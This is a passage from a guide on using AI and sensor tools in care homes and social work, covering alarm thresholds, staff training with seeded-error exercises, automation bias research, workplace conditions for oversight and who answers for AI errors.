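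| A camera | Show staff what happened | They may see her undressed |

The night checks that sensors replace are intrusive too. A stranger with a torch who opens the door every two hours may frighten Joan more than a small box on the wall would. If the home compares a sensor with these checks, and not only with no night care, it may find that the sensor is the least restrictive choice for some residents.

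The group decides to try the first option for a week. If Joan still gets up alone, the home will try a movement sensor for four weeks, at night only and without sound recording. Its risk record might look like this.

| Possible harm | How likely and how bad | Safeguard | Owner | Stop or change if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor misses a fall | Occasional; could kill her | Keep checks at midnight and 4am | Senior night worker | It misses one fall |
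| Joan finds the device frightening | Possible; serious | Introduce it with her daughter there | Her regular care worker | She covers it, points at it in distress or sleeps worse for three nights |
| Staff use it to keep her in bed | Possible; serious | Walk with her unless she wants to go back | Manager | Staff turn her back two nights running |
| She loses company at night | Likely; moderate | Whoever answers an alert stays until she settles | Senior night worker | Visits become shorter over a week |
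| The supplier reuses her data | Unlikely; serious | Forbid it in the contract | Manager | Anyone finds such a use |

If the sensor misses a fall, the home brings back the full night checks that day and then investigates. If Joan's daughter brings in her own camera, the group should go through the same steps, because a relative's camera also shows Joan and the staff to someone who isn't in the room. Lacey reports that practitioners want clearer guidance on cameras that families install.

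### When the pain app and Joan disagree

Suppose the home also tries the pain app. One morning it gives Joan a low pain score while she lies still. Fifteen minutes later, as a care worker turns her to put on her stockings, Joan cries out and grips the bed rail. The worker should stop, make her comfortable, look for a cause such as swelling or a new bruise, and call the nurse. The worker should not keep repeating the assessment to get a score that matches what she saw.

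Both observations may be correct, because the app assessed Joan at rest and arthritis often hurts on movement. The worker's note should therefore give the timing: "App low at 7.10, lying still. Cried out and held left hip when turned at 7.25. Nurse called 7.30." The nurse can then decide on treatment, and staff can assess Joan again while she is moving and after any pain relief.

If the app instead gives a high score while Joan is eating breakfast and humming, the worker should still check her, since people with dementia can be in pain without any change that others recognise. But a grimace might also come from bright light or a badly fitting denture. A warning from either the app or Joan's behaviour is enough reason to look more closely and tell the nurse, but not enough on its own to give a strong painkiller, which could make a frail woman drowsy and cause another fall.

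Staff can record Joan's score on several comfortable days to make later disagreements with the app easier to judge, because a rise from that baseline may be more informative than the score alone. As with any other tool, the home should also ask the supplier for results by group, and for independent tests on people with severe dementia, including during movement. If the app and the staff who know Joan disagree repeatedly, the nurse should decide whether to stop using it for her.

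### One real alarm in 21

A sensor that suits Joan may still cause problems across the whole home. Suppose 40 residents have sensors, which together detect every real event, such as a fall or a choking fit, but also give eight false alarms a night. If real events happen an average of 0.4 times a night, staff answer an average of 8.4 alarms a night, of which about one in 21 (4.8%) is real.

This looks good to a supplier, because each resident causes a false alarm only once every five nights. Residents may also sleep better, because routinely checking each of the 40 residents four times a night would mean 160 visits, compared with about eight for the alarms.

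For the night worker, however, nearly every alarm is a waste of time. If alarms are independent, the chance that the next 50 are all false is about 9%, so a worker could go six nights without a real one. She will probably start to finish what she's doing before she answers. This is understandable, but it could leave a resident who has fallen on the floor for 20 minutes. ConsumerAffairs' *Clinicians explore using artificial intelligence to support home care*, which summarises research by the National Council on Aging in the United States, also warns that repeated false alarms waste carers' time and erode trust.

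False alarms can also be unfair even when the software is not biased. If three restless sleepers cause most of them, staff spend more of the night in those three rooms, and a quiet man who needs help to turn over waits longer.

### Choosing the threshold

As with a risk score, a setting that gives fewer false alarms will miss more real events. But the most sensitive setting isn't necessarily the safest, because an alarm protects a resident only if someone responds. The table gives invented figures for the same home over 30 nights with 12 real events.

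| Setting | Real events detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Alarms answered promptly | Real events reached promptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 12 | 240 | 1 in 21 | 70% | 8.4 |
| Middle | 11 | 120 | 1 in 12 | 90% | 9.9 |
| Least sensitive | 9 | 30 | 1 in 4 | 95% | 8.6 |

Here the middle setting is best, although it misses an event that the most sensitive one would detect. At the most sensitive setting, staff would reach more people in time if they answered more than about 83% of alarms promptly. A manager can find the real response rate from the times in the system's log, provided staff know the purpose is to choose the alarm setting, not to find fault with them.

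The home rarely needs one threshold for all 40 residents. Joan's sensor should react as soon as she sits up, because she is likely to fall within seconds of standing. A man who tosses about all night but never leaves his bed can have a less sensitive setting, and staff can check on him in person. The system can also send a silent message when somebody sits up and sound a loud alarm for a thud, so that workers know which one to run for. Whatever settings the manager chooses, the home should keep some in-person checks for residents who could come to serious harm without making a sound.

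## Training staff: skills by role and what trials show

A night worker may answer 20 false alarms for each real fall, and a social worker may sign dozens of accurate AI drafts before she meets one that contains an invented threat. Training has to prepare both for the rare case. Many courses explain what AI is and warn that it makes mistakes, but people who know this can still miss them, as doctors with at least 20 hours of AI training did in a 2025 trial.

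### What each role must be able to do

"Is aware of the risks of AI" is a poor training goal because nobody can see whether a worker has reached it. A better goal is a task that a colleague can watch, such as finding an invented sentence in a summary. The table lists such tasks and a way to set up each one.

| Role | What the person does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Care worker | Finds the line in an AI-drafted care plan that doesn't suit the resident | Change two lines in the plan of someone she looks after |
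| Care worker | Calls the nurse about signs of pain despite a low app score, and records both | Role play at a bedside |
| Care worker | Makes the agreed night check when the screen shows no alerts | Watch part of a shift |
| Social worker | Finds an invented statement in a summary | Seeded errors in a mock assessment |
| Social worker | Separates what the person said, what the AI inferred and what she concludes | Mark up one page in three colours |
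| Social worker | Justifies a decision without citing the software | Five minutes of questions from a colleague |
| Supervisor | Finds out what a draft omits by questioning the worker who made the visit | Give the worker a fact that the draft lacks |
| Supervisor | Sends back a report with an unsupported claim about risk | Put one such claim in a batch of five reports |
| Supervisor | Tests the reason for an override without penalising the worker for it | Role play with one good override and one bad one |
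| Service manager | States what each tool may finish, what it may draft and what a person must decide | Ask about a tool chosen at random |
| Service manager | Works out how many of a tool's warnings will be right locally | Supply the tool's detection and false alarm rates and the local rate of harm |
| Service manager | Switches a tool off and keeps the service running | Hold a drill, including one at night |

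The care worker's first test uses a real resident's plan because her knowledge of that resident makes her check valuable. She should be able to explain the fault aloud, because some care workers speak English as a second language and may find it especially hard to dispute a polished English sentence in writing, even when they know it is wrong.

A supervisor has a different difficulty, since she usually wasn't at the visit. Reading the draft more slowly may not help if it is internally consistent. She does better to ask the worker who visited, "What worried you in that house?" and then check whether the answer is in the draft.

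Each person has only three of the twelve acts to learn, which makes the training more manageable for a sector that struggles to train people at all. A senior colleague can test the care worker's three during an ordinary week. Housing LIN's *Findings from the 2025 Adult Social Care provider technology survey* reports that 52% of care providers in a government survey in England named training costs and high staff turnover as a barrier to care technology in general. The survey covered 1,085 providers, according to The Care Home Environment's *More than a quarter of care providers do not use tech* (2026). High turnover is also a reason to prefer short tests, which the home can repeat for each new starter, over a long course, because the home loses that training when the person who took it leaves.

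### What training social workers have had

Social Work England commissioned two reports on AI, both based on research from spring 2025. For the first, *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education*, Rothera and Macdonald (2025) surveyed and interviewed social workers, employers and educators in England. Among the social workers who had graduated in the previous five years, 86% had received no preparation for using AI in practice, and only 3% had learned to evaluate its output critically.

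Employers had done somewhat better. Of the social workers who used AI at work, 55% had some training or guidance available, while 37% had received nothing from their employer. The most common form was written instructions for the product, which 24% had received. Only 11% said anyone had encouraged them to evaluate the output critically, although employers and suppliers rely on them to do so.

Yet 68% of the social workers felt confident judging the quality of generative AI output. They may be right, since social workers read and correct reports in their work, but the survey did not test this skill. Fewer (47%) felt confident about using AI lawfully, ethically and responsibly.

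These percentages come from a small group of volunteers. For example, of the 155 social workers who answered the question about unofficial use, 37 (24%) said they had used generative AI without direction from their employer. The survey dates from March 2025, and both AI use and training have probably grown since then, so it is better evidence that a gap existed than of its current size.

Part of the gap begins at university. Educators told Rothera and Macdonald that their institutions often treat generative AI as cheating, which makes students reluctant to admit using it, even though their future employers will expect them to be good at it. Some educators take a more useful approach by asking students to generate text on a subject such as working with asylum seekers, then check it for accuracy and bias.

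The second report, *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (Haider, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 119 articles. Of the peer-reviewed ones, 95% came from health disciplines, so much of the advice that social work can draw on comes from hospitals. Seven social workers and a project manager with first-hand knowledge of the tools also commented on the findings. Their main concern was that AI cannot detect "something not said", which suggests that training should cover what people show as well as what they say.

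A much larger American survey found a similar shortage. For *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice*, Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,179 social workers between October 2025 and February 2026, of whom 63.5% used AI in their current role. A lack of training or understanding was a challenge for 26.6%, and 53.4% wanted training on the tools and how to use them well. However, only 9.8% said that lack of training had prevented them from using AI, so many who feel unprepared probably use it anyway. More than half of the respondents worked in clinical mental health, so the survey is a poor guide to an English council's child protection team.

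### Care leaders, courses and a day in Singapore

The most recent figures for care providers in England come from a survey by Care England, a charity that represents them, with the Institute for Ethics in AI and two other organisations. Lepone (2026) reported the results in October in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds*. Most of the care leaders who replied used AI daily and felt somewhat or very confident with it, despite little formal training. They also said that AI had given them new work, such as checking its output for accuracy, completeness and bias.

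Only 26 people took part. If 20 of 26 randomly chosen leaders used AI daily, the true share among all care leaders could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 91%. The survey is less reliable than that range suggests, because leaders who are interested in AI are more likely to answer questions about it. Leaders' own use of AI is also weak evidence of how their night staff use it. The survey is part of a qualitative study with 20 interviews, and a fuller account is expected later in 2026, according to Dementia Community's *Report documenting care leaders’ experiences of using AI published*. The survey can show what some leaders worry about, but it isn't a sound basis for a commissioner to estimate how many homes need training.

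Available training material tends to cover general knowledge. Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for social care in Wales* (2025), written by the consultancy CACI, explains terms such as "algorithm" and "hallucination" (false information that an AI system makes up) in plain language. It tells staff to check important output, but it also compares AI to a safety net that catches what workers miss. A care worker who sees the tool this way may check less, even though she is supposed to catch its mistakes. The guide adds that AI tools often become more accurate the longer people use them, which isn't a safe assumption when a council's forms and working practices keep changing.

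Skills for Care, the workforce body for adult social care in England, has the resources from a day of more than 30 AI sessions, according to Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice*. Managers can also take a level 5 qualification in digital leadership, launched in April 2025, with AI as an optional focus (Computer Weekly). On 16 November 2026, the technology trade body techUK and its partners held a free event in London for care providers. According to the programme in techUK's *AI in social care*, the event would cover what "human in the loop", a common name for human oversight, means from day to day. These opportunities are more likely to reach managers who can spend a day in London or study for a qualification than care workers on night shifts.

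In Singapore, the National Council of Social Service (NCSS) provides a free online introduction to data and AI for all employees of social service agencies, as described in its *Digital Skills Training*. Practitioners who want more training can take a one-day course at the National University of Singapore (NUS). NUS's *Using Large Language Models (LLMs) in Social Services* lists objectives that include writing effective instructions for a model, critically assessing the output, and running a model on the learner's own computer. Running a model this way could help agencies that don't want to send clients' details to an outside company. The September 2026 course cost S$648.55 for a social worker, which was too expensive to give to everyone. The objectives describe what learners should be able to do after the course, but they are not evidence that learners can do it.

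### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias has several causes, and a course that deals with only one of them may achieve little. One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer we see. In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People could see that the number came from a wheel, yet their median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

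An AI draft is harder to ignore than a random number from a wheel because it is a much more reasonable anchor. A social worker who first reads "moderate risk" will tend to ask whether the risk is a little higher or lower. If she had started from the child's bruises, she might have reached "high" without considering "moderate".

Fluent writing also makes a claim easier to accept. A muddled sentence in a colleague's hurried notes prompts a reader to ask what she meant, but an AI system can write an invented sentence as smoothly as a true one. Explanations may make this worse because they add more fluent text. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from AI, describes two studies of explanations. In one, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. In the other, by Jabbour and colleagues,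 biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Workers under time pressure can learn from experience to skip checks. Suppose one draft in 50 contains a serious error. A worker who skips the check saves half an hour every time, and 49 times out of 50 there is no serious error to miss. When an error does cause harm, it may be months later and in someone else's team. Like most people, she learns from the results she sees, so she wrongly concludes that skipping the check is safe, and telling her to be careful will not outweigh that experience.

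People can still reject wrong advice from a computer. In *Automation bias* (2012), a review of medical and other research, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that such advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. That is a serious increase, but it is far from people always following the advice. The pathologists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) did well. The AI was wrong in 120 of their 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and in 12 of those 120 a pathologist adopted its error and became less accurate.

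Twelve out of 5,264 is 0.2%, which is the figure a supplier would probably quote. If all 12 fell among the 120 wrong predictions, as they should, the rate when the AI was wrong is 10%. Training can change only the second rate, so a trainer needs to measure that one. The pathologists could also check the AI's answer against the tissue image, unlike a manager who has only a summary.

### Committing to a view first

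If the first answer people see anchors their judgement, perhaps they should write down their own before seeing the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, is the standard experiment on this idea. They asked 199 people online to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Others either decided first and could then change their answer, had to wait for the advice, or had to ask for it.

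The designs that made people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice but did not end it. People disliked the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort, so a service can't expect the same result from every member of staff. The main weakness for social care is that the headline result pools the three designs, so it is stronger evidence for slowing people down in some way than for having them write a view first.

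In a newer trial, *From tool to teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned clinicians to use AI for a first or a second opinion when making a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium*, both orders led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, although neither was automatically better than the AI alone. People who commit to a judgement first can therefore still benefit from good advice. But we can't tell from average accuracy with a good AI which order protects people better when the AI is wrong.

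Another objection is that someone who has written down an answer may defend it, so the method could replace the AI's anchor with her own. If the AI's answers are usually more accurate than hers, this would make decisions worse. The case for committing first is therefore strongest where the worker has information that the software lacks, such as what she saw on a home visit. If she also writes down what would change her mind, as in the steps for using a risk score, she has a fact to look for in the AI's answer.

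### Learning from the AI's mistakes

Another remedy is to let learners experience the errors. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey taught 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with help from an automated adviser. Some only heard that the adviser could fail, while others experienced failures during training. Afterwards, the second group checked the adviser's recommendations more thoroughly, but not always thoroughly enough.

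The study was very small, and its adviser was not modern AI. But it directly compared warning people about errors with letting them experience one, and many AI courses rely on warnings. The result also fits the explanation about time pressure, because a worker who has been caught out by a bad draft in training knows from experience that skipping the check can go wrong.

Training social workers to spot AI errors can make them too distrustful of AI. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often abandoned it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. Social workers who see only poor AI summaries in training may come to distrust all of them. They would then spend more time on drafts that were mostly right, or go back to their own notes, which also leave things out.

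### What AI-literacy courses achieve

The most relevant trial of doctors trained in AI came from Pakistan in 2025. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed at least 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

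The doctors who received sound advice averaged 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the planted errors averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the difference on those cases may have been about twice as large. The doctors could have ignored the advice, and they knew from their training that it could be wrong.

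In this trial, doctors still had a serious weakness after 20 hours of good general training. Most social workers and care workers will get far less, so a council can't treat a certificate from a short course as evidence that its staff will catch errors. AI-literacy courses may still be useful. Untrained doctors might have done much worse, but the trial couldn't test this because all 44 of its doctors were trained.

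The people in these experiments were doctors, clinicians or volunteers in laboratory tasks, not social care staff, so it isn't clear whether social workers would do better or worse. A social worker has met the person and can compare the draft with what she remembers, whereas the doctors had only a written case. But a judgement such as "struggling to cope" is much harder to prove wrong than a diagnosis, which usually has a correct answer that a doctor has studied for years. The randomised trial in Colorado involved social workers, but it tested the effect of displaying a risk score, not of training people to question one.

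The remedies are cheap enough for a service to try without waiting for better evidence, provided it measures their effects. In the session below, staff write down their own view before seeing the AI's output, and practise spotting the kinds of error that occur in real use. The session produces a score that the service can compare with later results.

### Forty statements, ten of them wrong

The session takes two hours, which is less than the two and a half hours that Swindon reported saving on a single assessment. Staff watch a filmed home visit, then check an AI-style draft that contains 40 numbered statements. Thirty are correct, and the other ten are seeded errors that the trainer has altered or invented.

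In this invented example, a social worker visits Maureen, who is 82 and lives with her son Neil. Colleagues can act the parts, so nobody's private life appears on screen.

| Kind of error | How many | What happens in the film | What the draft says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed word, number or name | 3 | "I don't light the gas any more." | "Maureen lights the gas herself." |
| Invented statement | 3 | Nobody mentions alcohol. | "Maureen says she does not drink." |
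| Inference presented as speech | 2 | "I've stopped going to church." | "Maureen reports feeling isolated." |
| Changed tone | 2 | "Neil has my bank card. He gets cross if I ask." | "Neil supports Maureen with her finances." |

The last line of the table is the most dangerous, because Neil may be taking his mother's money and the draft makes him sound helpful. A learner who only checks whether the film mentions money will approve the line.

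The 30 correct statements need as much care as the errors. If they are all dull, learners will reject whatever sounds odd, so some should be strange but true, such as "Maureen sleeps in her coat", and some of the errors should be bland. Two experienced colleagues should mark the draft separately beforehand. The trainer should rewrite any statement they disagree about, because it would be unfair for learners to lose a point over a matter of opinion.

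| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The trainer explains the task and says that the draft contains errors, but not how many |
| 10–30 | Everyone watches the film |
| 30–40 | Each person writes down the key facts and a provisional view of what Maureen needs |
| 40–75 | Each person accepts or rejects every statement, notes how sure they are, and can replay parts of the film |
| 75–80 | Each person lists what the draft left out |
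| 80–110 | The group scores the answers and discusses them |
| 110–120 | Each person checks eight new statements and compares the results |

People have 35 minutes, or a little over 50 seconds for each statement. They can replay the passages about gas, money and medicines but not the whole film, so they have to decide what matters most, as they would at work.

Trainees need a separate five minutes to look for omissions, because a list of the draft's statements cannot show what the draft left out. For example, the film might show a bolt on the outside of Maureen's bedroom door that the draft does not mention. A trainee who finds all ten seeded errors but misses the bolt has not yet learned to check an assessment. The trainer should record this result separately because finding omissions is a different skill from finding errors.

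Care workers can do the same exercise with a draft care plan and a film of an ordinary morning. A care home without time to make a film can use a role play instead, as long as someone records it so people can check what was said.

### Why one score is misleading

The trainer should count both the errors each person catches and how many of the 30 correct statements they wrongly reject. If only caught errors counted, someone who rejected every statement without reading it would get full marks.

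| Reviewer | Errors caught, out of 10 | Correct statements rejected, out of 30 | Percentage caught minus percentage wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 30 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| Suspicious | 9 | 12 | 90 − 40 = 50 |
| Careful | 8 | 3 | 80 − 10 = 70 |

The careful reviewer ranks third out of four on the first score but first on the subtraction in the last column. Both people who did no checking score zero on the subtraction, and someone who tossed a coin for every statement would also average zero. The percentage of all 40 statements marked correctly is not a good substitute, because a person who accepts everything would score 75%.

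Wrongly rejecting accurate AI output does harm. A suspicious worker may delete "Neil bolts her door at night" because it sounds like something software might invent, and so remove the most important sentence in the assessment. People's own work can also be wrongly suspected. An educator told Rothera and Macdonald that AI-detection software at an English university had flagged four students for plagiarism because their work was so good. Three of them turned out to be exceptionally able, and the university stopped using the tool.

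Experts sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes too little. With one of the AI systems in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted 67 wrong answers and distrusted 37 correct ones. The reported percentages imply that more than half of the answers they distrusted were correct. A course that only made these physicians more suspicious might have led them to trust fewer wrong answers but distrust more correct ones.

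The balance matters even more at work, where errors are rarer than in the exercise. Suppose 25 real assessments contain 1,000 statements, of which 20 are wrong. The careful reviewer would catch 16 errors and query 98 correct statements, while the suspicious one would catch 18 errors and query 392 correct statements. If each query means replaying a minute of the recording, the careful reviewer would spend about four minutes per assessment on false queries, and the suspicious one almost 16.

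Whether catching two more errors is worth that time depends on what the errors are. The trainer should choose the critical ones before the session, such as those about the gas and the bank card, and anyone who misses one should practise again, however many others they catch. About 98 of the careful reviewer's 114 queries would still be mistaken, so staff should learn to check the source before deleting a statement they have rejected.

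### Feedback and a second test

The half-hour of feedback is probably the most valuable part of the session, because people seldom find out at work which errors they missed. The group should start with the errors people confidently accepted. The trainer plays the relevant ten seconds of film and asks what made the sentence convincing. Answers such as "It sounded like something she would say" and "I'd have written that myself" are useful because they describe how readers come to miss errors in fluent text.

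After that, the group should look at the correct statements that people rejected. If half the group rejected "Maureen sleeps in her coat", the trainer can ask who replayed the film before deciding. People can also compare the draft with the view they wrote at the start. Someone who wrote "worried about the son" and then accepted the sentence about Neil's support has seen the draft anchor her own judgement.

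Six to eight weeks later, everyone should check a new draft about a different person, because reusing Maureen's case would measure their memory of it. The new draft should also contain a different number of errors, or people will stop looking when they reach ten. Half of the group should start with each draft and then swap, because one draft may be easier than the other.

Individual scores are too uncertain to use in appraisals. A worker who catches eight errors out of ten might have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Even if her true rate stayed at 70%, she would score at least two points higher on the second test almost one time in four by luck alone. Staff who expect to be appraised on their scores will also reject anything doubtful to protect themselves. The average for a team of 12 is more informative, especially when broken down by kind of error. If nearly everyone catches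 incorrect numbers but misses changes in tone, the next session should concentrate on tone.

A rise in the average score doesn't prove that the feedback caused it, since people may have become used to the test. To check, a service can give the feedback to a randomly chosen half of the team after the first test, and to the rest after the second. With six people in each half, this would detect only a very large effect. Ten councils could run a proper trial with social care staff at little extra cost if they used the same drafts and pooled their results.

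Even a good score in the second test probably overstates how many errors people will catch at work, because a quarter of the statements in the exercise are wrong and everyone knows to look for errors. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A social worker who finds eight out of ten errors in training may find fewer in the fourth draft of the day, after reading 30 correct statements.

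## Keeping oversight working: time, supervision and audit

In a training session, a social worker has a film she can replay, 35 minutes for one draft and permission to reject any sentence in it. If she lacks these at work, she can miss errors she knows how to recognise. More training won't help her, so her manager has to find out which of these conditions is missing.

### Four conditions that defeat a trained reviewer

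| Problem | Sign that reveals it | Management change |
|---|---|---|
| No time to check | Staff sign long drafts as quickly as short ones | Count checking as casework when allocating cases |
| No access to the source | Nobody replays a recording or opens the original records | Keep the audio until sign-off; link each statement to its source |
| No authority to delay | Nobody ever sends a draft back, but staff voice doubts in private | Give reviewers a written right to withhold a signature, and name a manager who will back them |
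| Targets that reward speed | Team meetings cover minutes saved but not errors found | Report errors next to time saved, and deduct checking time from the saving |

A worker may need only two minutes to check a short note of a visit she remembers well, so a manager who sees a quick signature should ask her about it before concluding that she was careless. If managers use the software's log to discipline people, staff will soon learn to leave drafts open so that they appear to have spent longer checking them.

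Time is the easiest of the four to lose. Professional Social Work Magazine reports that one manager in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. If each visit produces a draft that takes an hour to check properly, checking would take ten hours of a five-day week instead of five. Most of the social workers in the study could still decide how to use the time they saved, according to Parker, but a team leader thought that higher caseloads might later absorb it. Before that happens, a manager could time a thorough check of ten typical drafts and allow for that time when setting caseloads.

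Access to the source helps only if the reviewer looks at it with an open mind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis by Sánchez (2026), describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the National Health Service (NHS). On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, although they had the same X-rays both times. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors. But it suggests that a link to the recording will not help a reviewer who has already concluded from the draft that there is nothing to find.

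A worker's authority to challenge AI is harder to see from outside. In CELCIS's webinar *Is AI your new critical friend in social work practice?* (2026), Beth Weaver of the University of Strathclyde says there is little evidence that people override AI. She says they may not feel entitled to challenge it or may not know how to raise a concern. Allegheny's screeners often overrode their risk score, so deferring to AI is not inevitable. In child protection, though, a right to delay needs a limit, because a child can come to harm while an assessment waits for a signature. The worker should be able to delay signing, mark the draft as unchecked, and still act on what she saw to protect the child.

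Targets can undo the other three changes. One social worker told the Ada researchers that team discussions were mostly about how people used the tool and how much time it had saved, "rather than a quality aspect". This was partly because their managers were under pressure to show a return on the money spent. But an estimate of time saved is too high if it leaves out the time spent on checking and later corrections, and a finance director should want an accurate figure too.

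### The nearest person takes the blame

An article in the British Association of Social Workers (BASW) magazine repeats the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccuracies in AI-written notes. The article gives no example of a social worker being disciplined for missing an AI error.

Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has received referrals about the misuse of AI. These claims and referrals do not establish that anyone was at fault. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) says professionals are responsible for checking the output of any AI they use, and that failing to do so could lead to referral to a regulator,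 disciplinary action or a negligence claim.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with limited control over an automated system unfairly takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve then jammed open and water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which led them to think there was too much water and switch off the emergency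 pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe and had told staff to test the valves in a way that cut corners. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to explaining it by those actions alone.

Garrett, a social work academic, applies the idea to Magic Notes and Copilot in Britain and questions the AI industry's assurance that the "human in the loop" can override the software. The comparison with the operators closely fits a manager who approves a summary without seeing the file, or a night worker whose screen shows no alerts. It fits less well for a social worker who has just spent an hour with the family, because she has better information than the software and can write the note herself.

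### What worker, employer and supplier should each answer for

There is a good case for keeping that social worker accountable, because she may be the only person who can tell that a client never mentioned suicide. If responsibility for the sentence passed to the supplier, she would have less reason to check it, and the family would lose a named person who can explain and correct the record.

But she should be accountable only for what she could have found. Hundreds of American hospitals, for example, used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so no individual could have judged the model's overall performance.

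A reasonable rule is that each party answers for the failures it was best placed to prevent.

| Party | Duties | A failure it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Check the draft against what she saw and heard; record her reasons; report errors; refuse to sign what she can't check | She had an hour to check and pasted the draft in unread |
| Employer | Test and choose the tool; provide time, access and training; audit the results; suspend the tool if necessary | It allowed two minutes for a check that takes an hour |
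| Supplier | Publish error rates by group; disclose known faults; give notice of updates; warn every customer when one finds a serious error | It knew that the tool dropped negatives in some accents and told nobody |

More than one party can be at fault for the same error. If a worker pastes in a draft without reading it, and the draft contains a fault the supplier had hidden, her carelessness does not excuse the supplier. A council and its supplier can agree in their contract who pays for a mistake, but the contract can't remove the worker's duties to her regulator or the council's duties to the family.

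Much of the burden of oversight currently falls on individual workers. Social workers told the Ada researchers that they took on full responsibility for the tools, and Parker argues that they carry risks they cannot assess, which come from the underlying AI models. The UK has little regulation of those models. Parker also found that councils had no detailed comparisons of the products' accuracy or bias. Sánchez reports that in the EU, the AI Act's duty on employers to support human reviewers will not apply to high-risk public services until 2 December 2027, because a postponement became law in July 2026.

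Buyers can still do a lot without a new law. BASW has warned that suppliers may play down problems with their products, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*. In the CELCIS webinar, Tarsem Singh Cooner of the University of Birmingham describes suppliers who offer councils a six-week trial. Staff are delighted by the time they save, but six weeks is too short to show the long-term effects. Official approval isn't a substitute for a proper test either. Mondaq reports that Ontario's procurement agency had approved the tools that produced the invented medical notes. Abridge, an American supplier, says it compares new versions of its software directly with earlier ones, according to HealthDay. A council could make sharing the results of such comparisons a condition of purchase.

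### Skills that fade, and skills that never form

Even a worker with enough time and authority can't check a draft if she has lost the skill of writing one. This loss is called deskilling, a term that also covers new workers who never learn the skill because a tool has always done the work.

The worry about new staff is the more serious of the two. Caroline Webb, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, told the CELCIS webinar that the first social workers who have never known practice without AI are only now qualifying. A participant in Weaver's pilot study thought a newer worker might use AI as "a bit more of a crutch". Part of the concern is that writing is a way of thinking. A student who describes a child's injuries and the mother's account of them in her own words may notice only as she writes that the two don't match.

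Writing notes doesn't always help social workers reflect. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), accepts that it can, but observes that a social worker who writes them in the evening, exhausted by a large caseload, is unlikely to reflect much. If she had a good AI draft to work from and got more rest, she might be able to give the family more thought.

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and a standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths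 on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be small. The doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

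The researchers used existing records and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Sánchez notes that a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could therefore explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

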